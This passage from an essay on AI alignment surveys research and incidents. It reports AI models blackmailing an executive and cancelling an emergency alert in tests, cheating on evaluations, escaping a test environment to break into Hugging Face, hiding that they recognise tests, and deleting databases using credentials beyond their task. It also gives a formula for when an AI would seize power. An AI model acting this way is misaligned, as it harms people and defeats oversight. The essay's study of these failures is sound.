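He points out that natural selection could not have made humans want genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it until recently. A language model learns what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" early, before developers have finished shaping its motives. He grants that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks that having them early makes its motives more likely to form around them.

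Carlsmith also thinks current models behave better than one would expect of extremely alien minds. Fairly basic training has produced good conduct that carries over reasonably well to new situations. People often cite Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, but he says they should also count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easier. When models deceive people or resist shutdown in tests, they mostly do so for reasons people can follow, such as finishing the task. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he said this could change fast.

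Even so, he finds it quite plausible that current models have strange motives, and calls some records of their reasoning "fairly creepy". His main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what follows from this. An AI that ran the whole future according to its own values would need almost perfect values, because it would push any flaw to an extreme. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be much less perfect. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, but many are still reliable enough to use.

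Carlsmith describes the choice to rebel in terms of four motives, which a rough formula can combine. The AI tries to seize power if

*p*G − (1 − *p*)F − I > S

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *G* is how much it wants the power, *F* is how much it wants to avoid failing, *I* is its aversion to the methods it would have to use, and *S* is the value it puts on its best permitted option. Suppose *G* = 10, *F* = 50, *I* = 2 and *S* = 3. With a 99% chance of success, the left side is 7.4, which is more than *S*, so the AI rebels. With an 80% chance, the left side is −4, so the AI takes its best permitted option.

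Yudkowsky and Soares expect *p* to be close to 1, so fear of failure would barely deter the AI. They also expect the AI to have so many routes to power that at least one avoids whatever it is averse to. An AI that won't lie, for example, might find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith rejects these assumptions for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the work of making later ones safe. He is less confident in rejecting them for a system as strong as P1 describes. Relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power over people seems "extremely dangerous" to him too.

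An AI could meet Carlsmith's standard and still be completely indifferent to human welfare, because people would be relying on its refusal to take certain actions. His reply therefore bears on P4, which assumes that nothing restrains the system, at least as much as on P2.

### What models prefer when researchers ask them

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value. They showed language models pairs of short descriptions of possible outcomes, asked which they preferred, and repeated each question with the order reversed. They then looked for scores that would explain the answers, using the rule

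P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

The μ terms are the average values a model places on the two outcomes, the σ terms measure how much its judgements vary, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have equal averages, the model picks each half the time. If A's average is higher by 1 and both σ terms are 0.5, it picks A about 92% of the time. Larger models' answers fitted such scores better, so their stated preferences were more coherent.

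Some of the preferences were ugly. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives in their questions and estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These results suggest bias and some self-regard, but not indifference to people, because an indifferent system would have no exchange rate between lives.

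These preferences are also only answers to questions. A model that says it prefers one outcome might act differently when carrying out a task, and its answers may depend on how the researchers word the choice. Larger models' preferences were more coherent. If that trend continues, a superhuman system might pursue its preferences more consistently, and the experiment gives no assurance that they would be good ones.

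### Tests in which a model could harm someone

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested actions instead. It put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a more extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

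This is instrumental harm, because the executive, Kyle, stands in the model's way. The models' written reasoning doesn't look like strict indifference. One model, told to serve American interests, noted that its plan could count as blackmail and called it "an ethical gray area", but went ahead because the stakes were high. It appears to have given Kyle's interests some weight but its assignment more, which leaves him little better off than if it had been indifferent.

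Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few good alternatives, so the rates don't measure how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim of the dramatic story was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The tests still show that models trained to be harmless in conversation could cause serious harm when given a job and some tools.

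### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated the cause and tried to remove it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. The model seemed to treat Kyle's emails as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

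If so, human text contained a bad example as well as the good concepts that Carlsmith emphasises. Kutasov and colleagues therefore generated stories about AIs that behave well, and trained models on them along with documents about Claude's constitution. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

They also compared several kinds of example conversation. The rates below are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

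| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI turns down similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% or less |

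Ten thousand examples of an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation made little difference until they included reasons. The advice conversations are more striking because the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate rose back to 19%.

The advice data also improved behaviour in a broader audit, where training on close copies of the tests helped much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models about equally safe.

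This is good evidence against the view that training can only teach a model to pass the tests it is trained on, but weaker evidence that a model cares about anyone. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

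### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from the gap between what developers reward and what they want, and cheating is the most visible form of that gap. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

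The rates below for GPT and the newer Gemini models come from Gray Swan's own pages, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
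| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that present methods produce the same outcome whatever developers do. But a low rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get round the rules.

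A model could cheat on every task and still refuse to hurt anybody, so these rates measure concern for people only indirectly. Two other findings connect cheating with disregard for people. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face was a real victim, unlike Kyle, and the agents had no apparent quarrel with it. Its security was an obstacle to scoring well on the test.

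### Models that recognise a test

All the laboratory results depend on how a model behaves when it knows or suspects that the situation is artificial. One version of the blackmail test asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become vastly better at realising when it was being tested.

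Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. If researchers observe misbehaviour in 1% of all their tests, the model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real.

An artificial scenario can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as fiction, it may have behaved worse than it would have in a real office. Bad results in artificial scenarios are therefore ambiguous too, though a developer has more reason to worry that good results are misleading.

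Researchers can no longer rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to translate another copy's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and a third to reconstruct the activity from those sentences. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the sentences must contain. Applying this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

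The need for such methods is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A superhuman system could be even harder to test, since it might recognise nearly every test and understand what its examiners hoped to see.

### How far alignment training carries over

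Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in the same update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalized well, but the most obvious method did not.

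In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear drives that nobody has noticed because they have not yet led to bad behaviour.

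People who think well of current models can therefore still be pessimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned". He said that choosing whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection or what a typical human would want would be a close call, but that he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about alignment in the future.

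Kutasov and colleagues warn that AI companies are rapidly expanding reinforcement learning that rewards results, so safety training that used to carry over may no longer do so. This is a reason for caution, because any concern for people that a model has picked up from human text and its assistant character has to survive that reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution did survive reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was itself aimed at making the model harmless.

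## Avoiding harm without listing everything people value

Even a system with no concern for people might be safe if its task were small and it stopped once the task was done. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) uses Disney's *Fantasia*, which retells the sorcerer's apprentice story that Wiener had cited, to show why this is hard to arrange. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

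Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even though this score has a maximum, the broom has a reason to keep fetching water after the cauldron looks full, because it maximises its expected score and can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure, its expected score is 0.999. If another bucket would make it 99.95% sure, fetching one would raise its expected score to 0.9995, so it fetches one. Spilling water on the floor doesn't lower its score. The factory with a target of exactly 15 widgets had the same incentive to keep going.

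Mickey could add terms to the score to protect the floor, the furniture and anyone who might drown. Each term protects only something he has thought of, and an optimiser may push whatever he leaves out to an extreme. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to discourage needless changes in general, without listing everything that matters.

### A penalty for changing the world

A side effect is a change to the world that the assigned task did not call for, such as the wet floor. The usual proposal subtracts a penalty for change from the reward for the task:

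total reward = task reward − λ × distance from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change from it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with two tasks. One robot has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. Without a penalty, the first would break the vase and the second would break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the reward for saving time, but the penalty for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also stop the second robot from making the omelette.

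*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes what such a penalty would have to do for a very capable system. A team that asks for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease would welcome a plan to rent computers and search for remedies, but not one that fills the world with robotic laboratories and badly damages the biosphere. The paper lists penalties of this kind as an open problem. The best-known proposals followed within three years, and researchers first tested them in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

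### Three baselines

Two of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds contain a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns its reward by lifting the vase off. In the other, the belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the robot only has to walk past. The three main baselines lead to three different results across these two gridworlds.

| Baseline | What the robot's world is compared with | What the robot does |
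|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The vase is whole and the sushi uneaten | It saves the vase, but also takes the sushi before the person can eat it |
| Inaction | The robot never acted, so the vase is broken and the sushi eaten | It saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The robot did nothing instead of its latest action | It saves the vase and leaves the sushi alone |

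With the starting state as the baseline, the robot is penalized for every change, including those that other people make, so it has a reason to stop them. With the inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for the rescued vase until the vase is broken, because an intact vase differs from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change.

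The stepwise baseline alone misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that moment, and by the time the vase smashes, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one in which the robot acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on.

### Two measures of distance

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure is relative reachability. Let R(*s*; *x*) be how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the route is long, and 0 if there is no route. The distance between the current state *s* and the baseline *s*′ is then

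*d*(*s*; *s*′) = average over all states *x* of max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

This penalty measures the average loss of options. Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so an agent that had broken one vase had already incurred the maximum penalty and had no reason to spare the other 99.

The difference matters in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one, which pushes it aside. Neither push lets the agent return exactly to where it began, so the older measure gives both the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short route. Suppose that, of 100 possible arrangements, pushing the box aside puts 10 out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach. The distances are then 0.1 and 0.6. With λ = 20, the penalties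 are 2 and 12, so the short route is no longer worth the few steps it saves. In the experiment, agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)|

Here Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the highest score the agent could get on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The sum runs over a set of extra goals that the agent isn't rewarded for. Before multiplying by λ, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could score on those goals after doing nothing.

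The extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that remains able to achieve many random goals will probably also remain able to achieve the goal its designers should have given it. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. In one test, an off switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. AUP stopped the agent from disabling the switch, because escaping shutdown greatly increases what the agent can achieve. Relative reachability did not, because staying on removes none of the agent's options. When the agent could predict its surroundings perfectly, AUP produced the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. Relative reachability did so in three, and an ordinary agent in two.

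### What followed

In his 2022 thesis, Turner applied AUP to larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where it reduced side effects without making the agent worse at its task. He also wrote that he had no reliable way to keep AI agents from seeking power. Research on the older methods continues on a modest scale. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline.

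Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for modern AI agents. They point out that the original requires working out the best course of action for every extra goal, has no principled way to set λ, and guarantees nothing about how often the agent will fail. In their version, several weaker models or other checks score each proposed action, and the penalty depends on how far these scores differ from those for a cautious default. The system then adjusts λ as it goes:

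new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe step, α is the failure rate that people will accept, and η controls how fast λ changes. If α is 5% and η is 1, a failure raises λ by 0.95 and a safe step lowers it by 0.05, so λ settles at a level where about one step in 20 fails. In a programming test, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that Overman and Bayati had deliberately misaligned. But the guarantee covers an average over many steps, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

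Software developers also use simpler versions of these ideas. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) checks for unrequested changes by comparing files with the original project, in effect using the starting state as a baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions and a common standard that lets developers label a tool as destructive.

### How the penalties fail

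Restoring the baseline can mean undoing the good that a task has done. Under the inaction baseline, a system that cured a fatal disease would have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway. The stepwise baseline removes that reason, but it can discourage a system from preventing harm it has set in motion. Suppose the broom opens a tap to fill the cauldron. Doing nothing would then lead to a flood, so AUP penalises turning the tap off as a change. People want the tap off and the patients alive, but a comparison with the baseline doesn't show which effects they want undone.

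A system with a starting-state baseline has an incentive to block changes that people make. In a sushi restaurant this is a nuisance, but a superhuman system could stop people from building houses, changing their laws or growing old. The stepwise baseline largely removes this incentive, however capable the system is.

Allowing large, useful projects while ruling out harmful ones is harder, because a useful project such as curing a common disease is meant to change millions of lives. Suppose a careful plan scores 10 points for the cure and changes the world by 8 units, mostly because patients get better. A drastic plan works faster and scores 11 points, but it changes the world by 10 units because it also destroys forests.

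| Plan | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful cure | 7.6 | 2 | −2 |
| Drastic cure | 8 | 1 | −4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system chooses the drastic cure if λ is too low and does nothing if λ is too high. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system becomes useful. That works here because the system switches from doing nothing to the careful cure when λ falls below 1.25. But if the drastic plan earned 16 points instead of 11, the system would do nothing above λ = 1.6 and choose the drastic cure below it. No value of λ would produce the careful cure, so lowering λ until the system acted would lead to disaster. A more capable system is likely to find more plans of this kind.

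If a penalty is strict enough to prevent an AI from making any large change, the AI also can't stop other developers from building something dangerous. Yudkowsky raised this objection to harmless but useless systems.

Reversibility is also a weaker safeguard against a superhuman system, because both measures depend on what the agent can do. Felling a forest is a permanent loss to a robot that can't regrow it. But a system that could regrow the forest, or assemble a close copy of a dead person, might treat felling the forest or killing the person as a small, temporary change, even if it never restored either. A system with an impact penalty might also try to build a helper whose actions the penalty doesn't count. Soares describes a similar loophole, in which a system technically obeys an order to suspend itself while a second machine it has built carries on with the job. Taylor and colleagues,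 like Yudkowsky in 2001, reject long-term safeguards that work only until the system finds a way round them.

Designers need some human values to decide which changes count. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so rearranging a gravel path could matter more than a death if the path has enough possible arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning from human feedback. Even "doing nothing" can depend on what people consider normal. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to specify that for each kind of task. The problem doesn't necessarily get harder as systems become more capable, but mistakes in the weights would do more damage. Rough weights might still be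 enough to protect human survival, which is much easier to specify than everything people value.

### Agents that destroy data while doing their jobs

AI agents now cause accidental damage often enough for it to be studied. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three cases. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted an application's main database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, an agent working on an infrastructure project for DataTalks.Club deleted a database and its automatic backups. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS ran into a login problem during a test task, found a more powerful credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. All three databases were recovered using copies or recovery tools that the agents could not reach.

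*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory, because the computer reads "~" as that directory's name. The damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. These reports don't show how often agents cause damage, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing goes wrong.

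Controlled tests can measure how often AI models cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 ordinary office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted changes the user had not authorised. Kaya and colleagues gave small models database tasks with hidden hazards. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Anthropic monitored its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for misbehaviour.

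| Source | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Unauthorised changes | 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% to 25.9% by model |
| Kaya and colleagues | Permanent loss of protected data | 0% to 15%, by type of database |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Incidents in monitored use | Under 0.01% of completions |

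The rates aren't comparable because most of the tests included temptations or traps for the agent. In the office tasks, many of the problems came from ambiguous requests. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's email and two emails fit, the agent should ask which one, but models acted without asking in 38.8% of such tasks. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change, though not necessarily a harmful one. All 11 models tested are older than today's best.

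In the database tests, more than half of the losses involved only a backup copy. In one task, the agent had to remove everything that wasn't on a list of data the application used, and the backup wasn't on the list. This is the cauldron problem on a small scale, since the agent followed the instruction and destroyed something nobody had thought to mention. The database Cassandra lost nothing permanently because it saves a copy before anyone empties or deletes a table.

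Training can reduce these accidents, though progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. This resembles the robot that interferes with the sushi. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. According to OwnYourAI, a software vendor that reproduces the results, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88.

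Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In July, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

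Most of these accidents come from ignorance, unlike harm from an indifferent superhuman system. The agent that wiped the home directory misunderstood what its command would do. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Better predictions of what an action will do would prevent many such mistakes, but not harm from indifference.

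Some cases look more like indifference. The PocketOS agent looked for a way around an obstacle, and GPT-5.6 Sol often exceeded its authority when a task was hard. Anthropic says that in the incidents it found, Claude Mythos 5.1 was trying to complete the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. This is evidence against a hidden agenda, but an AI pursuing only its assigned task can still be indifferent to side effects, like the broom in *Fantasia*.

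The remedies differ as well. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user approves them. It also lets the agent inspect and undo its own work, and agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tests. Users don't need to define harm in advance, because they can look at the result and reject it. Nobody can hold back changes to the oceans or the atmosphere this way, and a superhuman system might make more changes than people could review.

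## What serving humanity's interests would mean

A perfect penalty for side effects would at best leave people as they are. The original problem was also to build a system that does people good, and the 2014 definition of "aligned" doesn't specify which goals are beneficial or who decides.

To compare the possible answers, suppose an AI could end ageing. The treatment would gradually replace people's brain cells with artificial ones, and countries would have to restrict births severely because hardly anyone would die. Most people today reject both changes.

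### Four accounts of people's interests

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things designers could align an AI with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. He then asks how people with different values could agree on fair principles. His discussion suggests four accounts of what serving people means.

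| What the system serves | What it does about ageing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People's present wishes | Leaves it alone | People may be misinformed, or resigned to ageing |
| The wishes they would have if better informed | Ends it if knowledge would change their minds | Nobody can easily check the prediction |
| Their welfare | Probably ends it, perhaps against their will | A benefit doesn't entitle anyone to impose it |
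| Fair terms between people who disagree | Probably treats only volunteers | Different fair procedures may give different answers |

Present wishes are the easiest to observe, and following them leaves people in charge. But Gabriel points out that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people face, and nobody has ever had the option of not ageing. The same behaviour can also fit many wishes. Someone who runs every morning may want to live longer or may just enjoy running. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people can get used to deprivation until they stop hoping for anything better. Acceptance of ageing could be this kind of resignation or a considered view. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since people may click on a link without benefiting from it.

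Better information might change many minds. For example, people might accept artificial brain cells after learning that the first patients had kept their memories and affections. But Gabriel, following Hume, notes that a fully informed and rational person can still want to harm others. The system also has to predict what people would want, and the further its prediction is from what they say they want, the more acting on it resembles overruling them.

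Gabriel finds relatively little disagreement about welfare, because most people count things like health, security and relationships as part of a good life. Ageing destroys health, so this account favours ending it. But welfare also includes autonomy and, for many people, raising children. Doing what is in people's interest is also not always right. Gabriel's example is a society that averts violence by scapegoating an innocent person.

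He therefore looks for principles that people could accept while still disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everybody by evidence and reason, he says, so a powerful AI built on that theory would impose it on the rest. He considers three ways of finding fair principles:

- **Human rights.** These already have support in many cultures. They would rule out treating people by force, but there is less agreement on whether anyone has a right to receive the treatment.
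- **A veil of ignorance.** In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might insist on some human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain and those who lose, so the treatment could not go only to the rich.
- **Social choice.** People's views could be combined by a formula, or people could debate and vote.

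None of these makes the case easy. If volunteers stop dying, everyone else must accept either a growing population or tighter limits on births. People can also appear to agree when they don't. A survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which Gabriel discusses, found that they converged on words such as "fairness" but differed about what the words meant. Companies and other private bodies wrote the largest share, and Africa and South America had little representation.

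Gabriel also doubts that engineers can build a system first and add its values later. Reinforcement learning suits utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest total happiness, because both involve maximising a quantity. It may be harder to train a system to treat a right as a limit that no amount of reward justifies crossing.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where people would agree. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

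For the whole of humanity, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The system models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, as with Fred and the boxes.
3. It allows for more and better thinking. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week.
4. It takes account of how people wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include the murder.
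5. It predicts how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".
6. It looks for wishes on which the results agree, and leaves options open where they diverge.
7. It asks whether people would want it to use this procedure at all, and can replace the procedure or shut itself down if they would not.

The system would track three kinds of doubt. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The system would also give more weight to strong, settled wishes instead of taking a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

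He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. But before he finished the essay, he moved these rules about agreement out of the starting procedure and into a list of things humanity might choose later.

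Ageing is one of Yudkowsky's examples. He calls it a current "background rule" of life and says he would prefer the opposite. But his preference would count no more than anyone else's. If nearly everyone would welcome a treatment for ageing after learning and thinking more, the system might introduce it despite today's objections. If people would still be divided, the system would leave the choice open.

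In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a similar argument for specifying an AI's values indirectly, by giving it a way to find them instead of a finished list. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics. People in earlier centuries were also confident about moral beliefs that now seem appalling. A list written today would probably preserve our own mistakes, which a superintelligence might be better at finding than we are. Yudkowsky adds that indirect specification gives rival groups less reason to fight over who writes the list. If terrorists were programming a superintelligence, he would not want them to write their present beliefs into it, so he argues that he should not write in his own.

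#### What if the wishes do not converge?

People who knew more might disagree more sharply. Reflection might lead one person to a life of religious devotion and another to a life of pleasure, with no further fact that would make them agree. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying the system should fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate. Such a failure would protect people from a bad guess but give them little help with the questions that divide them most.

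The result might also depend on how programmers define "knew more" or the order in which the system teaches people things. Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions may lead to different stable endpoints, and he doesn't mind as long as the endpoint is a good place to live. That is a large concession, because the programmers would have some influence over the outcome even if they tried to be neutral. He thinks they might get at least three attempts if the first result is bad, but that more would amount to picking the result they like.

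Agreement would not guarantee a decent outcome either. Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of people would be selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because that would impose the programmers' views on humanity. Instead, he suggests that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome, with the power only to approve or reject it. But a judge might also reject real progress. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

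### Whether humanity has shared interests

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that there is no coherent human interest for an AI to serve. Wars, colonialism and environmental destruction have repeatedly benefited some people at others' expense. The paper also cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking.

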